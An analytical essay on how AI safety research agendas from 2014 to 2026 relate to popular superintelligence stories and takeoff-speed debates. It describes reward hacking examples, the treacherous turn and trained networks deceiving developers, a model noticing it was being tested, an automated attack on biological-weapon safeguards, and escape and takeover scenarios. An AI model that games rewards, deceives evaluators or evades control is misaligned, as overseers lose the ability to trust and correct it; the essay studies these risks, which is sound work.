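Requiring zero mistakes makes sense if one mistake could be fatal. But the method gives people many chances to teach the system, so they don't have to foresee every problem before switching it on.

Russell and colleagues planned for failure more openly. They summarised research on control as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Unlike Urban, who dismissed containment, they recommended studying containers for dangerous AI systems and secure test-beds at different levels of capability. They allowed that containment might be too hard in general, and suggested designing a system and its container together if so.

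Amodei and colleagues thought developers could often fix the systems of 2016 without much harm. If an advertising system has a broken feedback loop, for example, the company notices bad results, replaces the system and loses some revenue. But they warned that such problems might become more severe as systems grew more complex and acted over longer periods.

### Goals written by hand

The agendas differ most from the popular accounts on how an AI gets its goals, and MIRI's differ more than one might expect. Urban assumed that programmers write an AI's motivation, but MIRI's Soares and Fallenstein had already called writing out people's full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". They compared it to recognising cats, which nobody can write a rule for but a system can learn from examples, and so proposed that machines should learn what people value.

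Researchers expected learning to go wrong in similar ways. If people label scenes of happy humans as good and scenes of suffering humans as bad, the simplest lesson may be that human-shaped things should look happy. A machine that learned this might build simple mechanical figures with smiles. Understanding what people meant would not be enough to make the machine do it, just as humans know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. This worry was in print before Urban's series appeared.

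Russell and colleagues also doubted that anyone could write a goal broad enough for a very capable system. Even the whole law, taken literally, would be unsatisfactory, because legislators assume that people will interpret their words sensibly. They illustrated the problem with narrower goals using an example from Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook. The designer of a robot vacuum cleaner should ask for a clean floor. If the robot is instead told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own dust container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again.

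Even a mathematical proof would not catch this mistake. A proof about software shows that if the environment meets conditions A, the system meets requirements R. The system can still cause trouble if the real environment doesn't meet A, or if somebody chose the wrong R, as with the vacuum cleaner, which meets its requirement perfectly. Russell and Norvig's example appeared in their 2010 edition, four years before *Superintelligence*, so computer scientists didn't need a popular account to learn that machines can follow bad instructions exactly.

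Taylor and colleagues asked whether a system with an imperfect goal could be safe if it pursued that goal less aggressively. They called this mild optimization, and took their main example from Bostrom's paperclip machine. A machine asked for only 1,000 paperclips might still use everything it can reach to make sure that it has counted correctly. Letting the machine accept any plan that is good enough doesn't help either. If a plan needs a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips, the first one the machine considers could be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet that requirement.

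Jessica Taylor had suggested that a system should instead choose at random from the best 1% of its possible actions, which she called quantilization. If one in a million of all its possible actions would cause a disaster, the risk is at most one in 10,000, because disastrous actions can be at most 100 times as common in the best 1% as they are overall. A system that always takes the single best action has no such limit on its risk, since that action may be disastrous. It is hard to find a range of actions in which a random choice is very safe but one in a hundred accomplishes the task.

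Of the four groups, Amodei and colleagues gave hand-written goals the largest role. They described reward hacking as a clever, easy solution that satisfies "the objective function that the designer writes down" but not what the designer meant. An office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes might close its eyes. One rewarded for cleaning messes might make more of them to clean up, like the vacuum cleaner. One rewarded for using bleach, because bleach use usually goes with clean floors, might pour the bleach down the drain.

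In 2016, people who trained a system by reinforcement learning often did write its reward function, so "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described ordinary practice and need not have drawn on Urban's posts. The paper traces only two of its five problems, reward hacking and side effects, to a wrong objective. In the other three, the designer has the right objective but can't check it often enough, or a robot does something dangerous while exploring, or it moves from an office to a factory where its training no longer applies. The paper also suggests that systems could learn to predict a person's judgement, an approach that Christiano and others tried the following year.

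### One dominant system

None of the four groups predicted that one machine would suppress all its rivals. Soares and Fallenstein came closest. In the revised version of their agenda, they wrote about agents with "a dominant ability to determine the future" and worried that such an agent would put extraordinary power into the hands of a few people. Most of the research problems in their agenda involve one agent and its operators.

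*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) later noted that these problems do not directly address systems that serve several groups of people. That gap is different from expecting one system to dominate, because a single machine could serve millions of people with conflicting interests, and thousands of machines could serve one owner. Soares and Fallenstein did consider more than one agent when they asked what an agent should do in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself.

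Taylor and colleagues also mostly studied one system and its overseers. Researchers often begin with one agent because it is the simplest case, so this focus is weak evidence that they expected a singleton. Russell and colleagues envisioned many AI systems that trade, drive, fight and attack one another's software. Amodei and colleagues compared side effects to externalities, the costs that one party's actions impose on others, and suggested that a robot should take other agents' interests into account.

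### Two lessons from one radio

Amodei and colleagues illustrated the danger with the same experiment that Soares and Fallenstein used. In work published in 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a regular oscillating signal. The algorithm found a circuit that worked as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

Soares and Fallenstein argued that testing isn't enough. A search process in the real world can exploit things its designers never thought of, and a superintelligent one could do so far more effectively. They wanted people to understand a task precisely before relying on a system to perform it. They compared this to computer chess. Nobody can search every possible game, but programmers need the idea of a tree of moves to understand why a practical shortcut should work.

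Amodei and colleagues concluded that unexpected solutions were already common enough to study. Their work on side effects shows how they hoped to proceed. A robot that gets a reward only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase if the vase is in its way. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but can't list everything else the robot might damage. A more general approach is to penalise change:

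score = reward for the task − w × distance(present state, starting state)

The weight w sets how much changes count. But this robot also has reason to stop people from changing anything. One could instead compare the present state with the state that would have resulted if the robot had stood still. But standing still is not always harmless, for instance if the robot was carrying something heavy. A measure of the distance between states is also hard to choose, because a spinning fan is either constantly changing or always the same, depending on how the designer describes it.

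Amodei and colleagues proposed testing such methods in simulated rooms, with the obstacles moved each time so that the robot could not just memorise their positions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) supplied a similar test. An agent has to reach a goal with a box in its way, and its reward doesn't depend on where it pushes the box. The researchers also score the agent separately, deducting 5 points if it leaves the box against a continuous wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner, because it can't undo those moves. Anyone with a new method could find out within days whether it helped. There was no comparable test for a solution to the Löbian obstacle, although mathematicians could check the proofs.

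When MIRI published its first agenda, a LessWrong reader doubted in *MIRI's technical research agenda* that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before there were capable machines. The reader had found even a primitive prototype "immensely valuable in thinking about safety". MIRI's choice to start with theory did not come from ignorance of machine learning, however. A participant in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) said that the fastest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but thought a system designed for safety from the beginning would look very different.

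Three years later, Taylor and colleagues turned to systems that might develop from existing methods. They drew on research into neural networks and suggested tests in Atari-like games with deliberate glitches. They wanted to learn from weak systems, but they rejected any solution that works only because a system is too ignorant or unimaginative to get around it.

### How well the agendas fit the pictures

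| Question | Soares and Fallenstein | Russell and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues | Amodei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeoff? | No stated speed, but AI improves itself | No, a possibility to study | No | No |
| Single attempt? | Partly: the system must accept correction from the start | No | Partly: no serious mistakes after a learning period | No |
| Goal written by hand? | No, the system should learn it | No, for very capable systems | No, the system should learn it | Often, as in ordinary practice |
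| One dominant system? | Nearly: one agent with great power | No | Not discussed | No |
| Learning from existing AI? | Very little | Yes | Yes, if the methods also suit stronger systems | Yes, above all |

Soares and Fallenstein's agenda fits the pictures best. They put theory before experiments and studied a machine that builds its own successors, choices that would suit someone who expected a fast climb and no second chance. But they finished the agenda before Urban wrote about the subject. They cited Bostrom's book throughout, so it may well have influenced how they presented their case. However, the argument for designing a safe system from scratch had already come up in the 2013 conversation, and Yudkowsky had helped develop the mathematics of trusting successors that same year. The sources that Soares, Fallenstein and Urban shared are a more likely explanation for the agenda's likeness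 to the pictures.

Taylor and colleagues' agenda fits the critics' account less well, and the other two hardly fit it at all. The order of the agendas is also hard for the critics to explain. While Urban's posts were spreading through 2015 and 2016, researchers were writing agendas that relied less on the pictures. Even MIRI planned to spend about half its research time on the machine-learning agenda. If the pictures had strongly influenced these researchers, one would expect the later agendas to rely on them more.

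This evidence has an important limit, because the people who wrote agendas in 2016 were not newcomers. Someone who read Urban as a student in 2015 would probably have needed several years before they could set an agenda. The four documents show what established researchers offered to newcomers, who could still have picked the parts that best matched a story they already knew. For example, a reader gripped by Urban's ninety-minute climb might have chosen the Löbian obstacle over the robot and the vase.

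### Why superintelligence is missing from *Concrete Problems*

Amodei and colleagues deliberately set superintelligence aside in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". In the introduction they wrote that public discussion of accidents had dwelt on "extreme scenarios", citing Bostrom's book as the example. They thought accidents could be discussed without such scenarios, which could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". For support they cited Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, who had both written critical responses to Bostrom. Near the end, they placed Bostrom's institute and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community" and contrasted that work with their own experiments.

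This part of the paper is a reaction to the popular debate, since people who had never encountered that debate would have had no reason to distance themselves from it. The authors may have sincerely found the scenarios unhelpful, or wanted a hearing from colleagues who were tired of them, as many in Krueger's laboratory were, or both. They never denied the long-term danger, and they hoped their work would be useful against "a broad variety of potential risks, both short- and long-term".

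They were also close to the people they called futurists. Christiano, one of the six authors, had written a technical report for MIRI in 2014. While working on *Concrete Problems*, he had a grant from the Future of Life Institute's first programme, which Musk funded. *Concrete Problems* thanks Jessica Taylor, Daniel Dewey and David Krueger for their help. Taylor and colleagues credited conversations with Christiano for some of their topics.

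Later writers therefore had good reason to connect *Concrete Problems* with older worries about superintelligence. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes AI safety as a field about the long-term risks of human-level AI and calls *Concrete Problems* the field's landmark paper.

Roytburg and Miller's stronger claim, that the paper is a technical version of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns, is most convincing for side effects. Amodei and colleagues warned that a goal about one part of the world may "implicitly express indifference" to everything else, almost exactly Hawking's point about the dam and the anthill. They also named an earlier source for the problem, a 2012 piece by Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute on how to give an AI a reduced impact. It came out three years before Hawking's answer and two years before Bostrom's book. This is a documented path from the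 specialists to the machine-learning researchers that doesn't require a popular account in between.

The evidence that popular accounts of superintelligence shaped research on reward hacking is mixed. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) cited theoretical work from MIRI's circle about machines that seize control of their own reward, but also studies of advertising systems and Goodhart's law, an economist's rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

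MIRI made a chart matching the problems in the three technical agendas, but warned that some of the similarities were very rough. Three of Amodei and colleagues' five problems have counterparts in the 2014 agenda: side effects, reward hacking and unfamiliar environments. A fourth, supervising a system when human attention is scarce, resembles a problem in MIRI's 2016 agenda. The fifth, safe exploration, has no counterpart in either. MIRI had an interest in showing that its concerns overlapped with those of Google researchers, so the chart may overstate the similarities.

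Amodei and colleagues described the same five problems differently. They found a sizeable body of earlier machine-learning research on safe exploration and unfamiliar environments, but much less on side effects and reward hacking, where they called their own suggestions preliminary. A researcher who had read only the machine-learning literature could easily have chosen to study safe exploration and unfamiliar environments, but would have found it harder to identify the other two problems without the specialists who had worried about superintelligence.

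## How the agendas changed from 2018 to 2026

The agendas of 2016 already relied less on popular accounts of superintelligence than MIRI's first agenda did. Most of the detailed arguments against a sudden takeoff came later, in 2018 and 2019. Their timing allows another test, since researchers who had chosen their problems because they expected a takeoff in hours should then have switched to different ones.

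### The case against a sudden takeoff

Garfinkel thought the argument in Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) had changed many minds. Futurists had long disagreed about whether human-level AI would come as a breakthrough in a small group or as a continuous acceleration spread much more widely. Christiano expected the acceleration, which he called a slow takeoff, and defined it so that events could prove him wrong. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles within a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

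In Christiano's slow takeoff, economic output doubles in four years, growing by about 19% a year, roughly six times its usual rate. That would be the fastest economic change in history, though Bostrom would call it a moderate takeoff.

Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of a superhuman AI would already transform industry and war. Whoever built the full version would then face rivals with nearly the same abilities.

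Christiano also answered the comparison with chimps, which is much of what makes the staircase persuasive. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimps' brains, yet humans build skyscrapers, so a small change in design could apparently produce an enormous gain. He replied that evolution had hardly selected chimps for building technology, which left easy improvements for a later species. AI developers try to make every system useful, so they should find such improvements as they go. This weakens the comparison but doesn't refute it, because developers can overlook an easy improvement for years.

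Yudkowsky was not persuaded by the essay. In September 2021 he went through it in an online chat and then argued with Christiano, its author (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). They differed mostly about the years before superintelligence. Christiano expected weaker AI to have radically changed the world by then, while he thought his opponents imagined a world much like that of 2018, except that one group was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Researchers could study nearly dangerous systems in the world Christiano expected, but would have very little to study in the other until it was too late.

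Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, traced the dispute back to the 2008 debate, in which Hanson expected many people to improve many technologies over decades. By 2023 the slow side expected much faster progress than that. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model, in which AI goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Alexander compared this to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

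### Improvement without a self-improving machine

Christiano disputed how quickly AI would improve, while Eric Drexler, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, disputed that the improvement had to happen within a single machine. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, started from the premise that advances in AI will let people automate more and more human tasks. These include the tasks that make up AI research, so people will automate those one by one, and each improvement will speed up the next. This is still an intelligence explosion, but it happens across an industry of tools, without any machine rewriting itself.

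Drexler also separated the development of a system from its use. A translation program might draw on deep knowledge of psychology and geophysics and still only translate text. Urban's Turry both writes the notes and improves itself. In Drexler's model, Robotica would have one system that writes notes, without research tools, and another that develops better note-writers, without an arm. People could test each new version before installing it.

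Drexler didn't think this arrangement was automatically safe. He expected it to help people who wanted to cause harm and to make dangerous agents easier to build. But he argued that agents that freely transform themselves would offer "no compelling value", because a collection of services could do the same work. His model allowed for agents with limited tasks, and companies have since built many agents, with more autonomy each year. So far he has been more accurate about how AI would improve than about demand for independent agents, which he underestimated.

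### Which conclusions depended on a jump

Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) examines how much of the older case for AI risk holds without a discontinuity, a jump in capability well above the earlier trend. He found that three of Bostrom's conclusions depended on such a jump. The first was that a single system could gain a decisive strategic advantage; without a jump, it would have rivals close behind. The second was that people could not solve alignment by trial and error. The third was the treacherous turn, in which a machine behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Without a jump, people would presumably see weaker machines try to deceive them and fail.

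Christiano and Grace dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities and still argued that people could gradually lose control to badly aligned systems. As one reader of Adamczewski's summary put it, this argument depends on the capability gap between AI and people, whereas a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the best AI and the second best.

The same reader argued that people might not fix the problem while the systems were still weak, because a slightly misaligned system might be hard to fix and still "aligned enough" to be worth using. Another reader imagined decades of worsening accidents in which some countries ban the research while others speed it up, hoping to learn how to make it safe.

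In a third comment, a reader gave the impression that many people who worked on sudden takeoff had never considered it likely, only likely enough to prepare for. If so, the test is less decisive, because someone who lowered the odds from 30% to 10% after reading Christiano might reasonably have continued with the same project.

Richard Ngo, who had listed six arguments for AI safety that year, also described how the field had changed over the previous decade. He saw more concern about whether a machine would adopt the goal its makers intended, and less about self-improving machines. More researchers expected a slow takeoff, and more thought it useful to align systems built with existing methods. Critics had disputed the claim that a highly capable AI must pursue its goals by maximising them without limit. Ngo stressed that he was new to the field and could be wrong about all this.

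Ngo offered three explanations and doubted that any one of them accounted for everything. New people might have joined because of the original arguments, then disagreed with them and developed their own. The original proponents might have changed their minds. Or they might always have held something like the newer views, and readers had misunderstood them. The first explanation matters most here because it would mean that Bostrom and his popularisers drew people into the field without determining which problems they worked on. Alex Turner's career fits it well, but Ngo had no figures to support it.

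### Goals that nobody wrote

Researchers still worried about misaligned goals after they stopped assuming that AI would take off suddenly and that its goal would be written explicitly. Evan Hubinger and four colleagues reformulated the concern in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches an immense number of possible networks for one that scores well. It may find a network that itself pursues a goal, and that goal only has to produce good scores during training. The goal may be the one the developers intended, or a different one that earns the same scores until circumstances change.

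Hubinger and colleagues were most worried about a network that understands it is in training. If its goal is something other than a high score, it still has reason to score well, because the developers would otherwise alter it. After release, it can pursue its own goal. This is the treacherous turn, but it doesn't require a badly worded instruction or a sudden increase in intelligence.

One of the five, Scott Garrabrant, worked at MIRI, so the revised worry came partly from the same circle as the original. Researchers who took it up had to study how training shapes a network. The 2019 argument was entirely theoretical, but studying training led them towards experiments as networks became more capable.

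### An automated researcher in four years

By 2023, companies had chatbots that could write code and summarise papers. That July, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced a new team that would try to solve the problem of aligning superintelligence within four years, using 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. They thought superintelligence could arrive that decade and might cause human extinction.

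Their plan was to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To train it, they would use AI systems to help people judge work too difficult to judge alone. They would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network. They would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods detected the misalignment.

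A reader of Urban would recognise the team's worry about machines far more intelligent than people, but not its method, which was to learn from existing models and align superintelligence "iteratively". Leike considered it much easier to align the next model in a series than to align a superintelligence directly. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the automated researcher as a trustworthy helper that would solve the rest of the problem. This plan relies on a stage when AI is good enough to help but still weak enough for people to check, and a takeoff in an afternoon would leave almost no such stage.

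The team did not last the four years, and many researchers had never liked the idea. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports how about 125 alignment researchers rated different kinds of research in early 2024. They were most excited about evaluations, which test what models can do or tend to do, and about interpretability. They were less excited about getting AI to solve alignment, and least excited about theory, including work on systems that accept correction.

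Only about 40% of these researchers had been in the field for two years or more. If the popular accounts of superintelligence from 2015 still drew newcomers to theory, this group should have favoured theory more than it did. The respondents didn't think current work was on track to solve alignment before human-level AI arrived, so optimism about that work doesn't explain their preferences. AE Studio suspected that evaluations and interpretability appealed to them partly because they offered measurable and prestigious results. The sample came mostly from people who saw a post on one of two forums, and may not represent researchers who don't read those forums.

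### Continuity as an official assumption

In March 2025 OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to regard the arrival of human-level AI as "a discontinuous moment", but had come to see the first such system as one point in a series. It reasoned that if AI advanced in a sudden jump, people could only practise for it, and should treat current systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to deserve. The best way to make the next system safe under gradual progress, it argued, was to release the current one and learn from it.

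OpenAI cited GPT-2, a language model it initially withheld in 2019, as an example of the older approach. Miles Brundage, who had reviewed Bostrom's book, later led policy research at OpenAI before leaving the company. According to Fortune (2025), he accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. He thought the staged release of GPT-2 had been an early case of learning from deployment, and that OpenAI's new account favoured releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

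OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has an obvious interest in concluding that selling them makes everyone safer. The conclusion could still be true, but this interest makes OpenAI's change of view poor evidence about takeoff. OpenAI had promised in the earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* to change its plans significantly if the harms of deployment began to outweigh the benefits.

*A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, written by a MIRI researcher in a personal capacity, points out a confusion in OpenAI's argument. Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the existing trend, however steep the trend is. OpenAI expected the world after human-level AI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, and expected the transformation to begin within a few years. Being able to predict such a change does not ensure that people will survive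 it.

The following month, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) handled this point more carefully for Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They assumed that AI would not improve in large jumps if its inputs, such as computing power and research effort, increased gradually. They deliberately assumed nothing about how fast it would improve in calendar time. They also thought it plausible that AI would automate research and start a runaway feedback loop.

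Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, and another that a run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. At fourfold a year, that increase would take between six and seven years. If automated research let developers make the same progress ten times as fast, it would take eight months. Shah and colleagues could still call this continuous, because capability would have kept pace with its inputs, but researchers would have only eight months to find and correct mistakes that they would otherwise have had more than six years to address.

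They recognised this, and suggested that AI might have to take over more of the safety work, with each generation of aligned AI eventually helping to align the next. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein had looked for a proof that a system could trust its successor. Shah and colleagues proposed better oversight, training on the cases most likely to go wrong, and repeated testing. Like most recent agendas, theirs also includes safeguards in case the finished model cannot be trusted.

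The plan covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks, and leaves new dangers from superintelligence for later. *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a commentary on the plan, calls the continuity assumption "scary as all hell". The plan would be in trouble if the assumption failed, because its iterative testing depends on it. But Shah and colleagues stated the assumption openly, so readers can check it against each new model, which nobody could do with a rate of four steps per second.

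Several of the people behind this plan came to AI safety through the older arguments. Two of its core contributors, Turner and Scott Emmons, did so after reading Bostrom. They and their co-authors worked from an assumption under which three of his main conclusions would not hold.

### The agendas of governments and institutes

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on research priorities. The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring them after release. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark helped plan it, a decade after writing about research priorities for the 2015 open letter. Malo Bourgon of MIRI also contributed.

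A second meeting followed in May 2026. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) devoted a separate chapter to society's ability to withstand accidents and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. They wanted research on screening orders for synthetic DNA, patching software faster, and reporting serious incidents. This research makes sense if people expect many failures that they can survive, though it wouldn't help against a machine that takes over in an afternoon.

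The 2026 report also contains evidence about the treacherous turn. When the evaluation group Apollo Research tested one of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 models, the model often remarked that it was in a test. Apollo concluded that it could not reliably tell from its results whether the model was aligned. Garfinkel had predicted that people would see clumsy deception before skilled deception. The model's remarks are roughly the kind of warning he had in mind, although a model can notice a test without deceiving anyone. The warning was easy to see because the model stated its suspicion, which a later model might not do.

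Casper and colleagues estimated that AI models anyone can download were 3 to 12 months behind the best ones. A lead of that length could be decisive if takeoff lasted days, but rivals would keep catching up if it lasted years. Casper and colleagues' proposals fit a takeoff lasting years better, since they include monitoring groups of agents and sharing safety information among competitors.

The consensus documents are better evidence of what governments and companies were willing to study than of what any contributor feared most, because people who disagree about superintelligence can all support better testing. Bourgon's contribution, for example, doesn't show that MIRI had stopped believing in a fast takeoff.

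Theoretical work also continued. In May 2025 the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an agenda based on the premise that no known technical safeguard would be reliable beyond human-level AI. The team planned to sketch safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe, and look for gaps that it hoped to turn into well-defined problems for established fields such as theoretical computer science. By early 2026, UK AISI was offering funding in *Our priority research areas* for research on systems that would not attempt dangerous actions in the first place. The institute pursued theory because existing methods might fail on more capable AI, which could be true at any takeoff speed.

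The table puts to four of these agendas the questions already asked of the early ones.

| Question | OpenAI, 2023 | Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Singapore, 2025 | Singapore, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeoff? | Speed uncertain, so prepare for the hardest case | No large jumps, but possibly very fast progress | No | No, but measure how far AI automates AI research |
| Single attempt? | No, align systems in stages | No, though severe harm calls for precautions in advance | No, use several layers of defence | No, and prepare society for failures |
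| Goal written by hand? | No | No | Partly: people specify the behaviour they want, then check the result | The same |
| One dominant system? | Not discussed | No | No | No, monitor many interacting agents |
| Learning from existing AI? | Yes | Yes, above all | Yes | Yes |

The later agendas resemble the pictures even less than the early ones did. This could be because the pictures were once influential and then lost support, but the order of events fits that explanation badly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the experiments on human preferences appeared before Christiano's essay on takeoff, so researchers were already changing direction when he published it, though some may have heard his arguments in private. Better models and new jobs over the same years would also have moved people in that direction.

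MIRI is an exception, because its leaders kept much more of the old picture, including the belief that people would get only one attempt. But that belief was not enough to keep MIRI putting theory first. In 2014 its leaders responded to their fear of the machines by trying to prove theorems about them. By 2024 they had much the same fear but were trying to stop the machines from being built. MIRI announced that January that it would put policy and communication ahead of research, because its leaders no longer expected the technical work to succeed in time.

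### The intelligence explosion on a calendar

While most researchers were moving away from the idea that AI could become superintelligent in seconds, the feedback loop behind that idea, in which AI improves AI, became a practical question. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. In the story, the company has an AI in March 2027 that programs better than the best human engineers, and it has a superintelligence around the end of that year.

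AI 2027 is a popular account in the tradition of Tim Urban's Turry story, and humanity goes extinct in one of its two endings. But the rise to superintelligence takes most of a year, hundreds of thousands of copies do the research, and a Chinese competitor is only months behind. The company's staff find evidence that their best model is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to stop using it. In the ending where people survive, the company goes back to a weaker model that its staff can understand. Urban's engineers suspect nothing until they are dying, so they never face that choice.

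Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, tried to calculate how fast AI could improve its own software. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) reduced much of the question to one number, r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software also increases the amount of research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

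If automated researchers need two months to double the software's efficiency the first time, the model gives these times for ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | About 4 years |
| 1 | The same | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | About 13 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | Under 7 months |

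However large r is, each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before, because twice as much research effort can at most double the pace. Urban's machine speeds up about 3.3 times with every step, which exceeds the model's limit if a step is one doubling. The model also leaves out the chips and time that experiments need, which would slow progress further. Because the whole process can't be shorter than the first doubling, the total time depends heavily on how fast automated researchers are when they start.

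In a later Forethought paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) guessed that such a loop had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into that time. These guesses are based on a model, and readers can substitute their own numbers. The loop would leave at least some months in which people could measure it and intervene.

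Yudkowsky and Soares kept more of the old picture in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow an AI rather than design it, so nobody chooses what it ends up wanting. This is close to Hubinger's concern, whereas in Urban's story programmers wrote the AI's goal. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people can practise only on systems too weak to kill them, and that the first system strong enough to do so will differ in ways that matter. In their story, a single AI called Sable escapes from its developer and takes months to gain power. Even in a slower takeoff, people would get no second attempt, because extinction is permanent. They would get more warnings, though, which Christiano's side would say are what developers need.

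### What the laboratories measured

AI companies have begun to report how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how the company's staff wrote ordinary code until 2023, pasted in short pieces from chatbots until 2025, and then let agents edit whole files. The company warned that people might be more likely to lose control of AI if it could fully build its successors. The Anthropic Institute's agenda includes publishing details of how much AI tools have sped up Anthropic's work.

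In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The share doubled nearly five times in six months, but it would pass 100% if it doubled twice more. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic relied on ratings from its own models for the estimate. Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't necessarily make it a quarter faster, since people may still have to wait for experiments or check the results.

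Some of Anthropic's narrower results are easier to interpret. Anthropic compared an automated system with people who had competed to get round the company's safeguards against biological weapons. Across 24 combinations of question and safeguard, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and tied once. It took a day or two, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. This is a large gain in speed on a task where success is fairly easy to recognise. In August 2026 Anthropic also described having Claude train other models to do better on public tests for faults such as deception, but acknowledged that progress in alignment is extremely hard to measure.

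Google DeepMind's reports differ on how much AI is speeding up its work. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that the company had found no significant acceleration in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of changes. At the end of November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major reason for recent gains. AI could be a major help without having changed the overall rate of progress, or the situation could have changed in the weeks between the two reports. Neither report describes anything close to the jump to superintelligence in a single afternoon that Urban imagined.

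The comparison with the old picture then looks like this.

| Account | Speed | Systems | Room for correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, 2015 | About two and a half hours from a child's understanding to far beyond any human | One | None |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Under a year | Many copies, with a rival close behind | One important decision, if people notice in time |
| Forethought, 2025 | Months to years | Many automated researchers | Depends on r and the starting speed |
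| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Months in their story, with no speed required | One | None after the first sufficiently strong system |
| Company reports, 2026 | Years so far | Many, under human supervision | People can still direct, check and delay the work |

The return of the feedback loop has changed research agendas, but in a different direction from 2014. Casper and colleagues asked for ways to measure how far AI has automated AI research, to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and to tell outside authorities when companies use powerful models internally. Researchers can do all of this work with existing models, but it is worthwhile only if the loop takes long enough for someone to read the measurements and act on them.

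Christiano, who did the most to make slow takeoff a respectable view, has not become less worried. Forbes Australia reported that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to cheat. In 2016 he had warned about an automated company with the same fault. His concern never depended on a takeoff within seconds, and most research programmes need more than three years.
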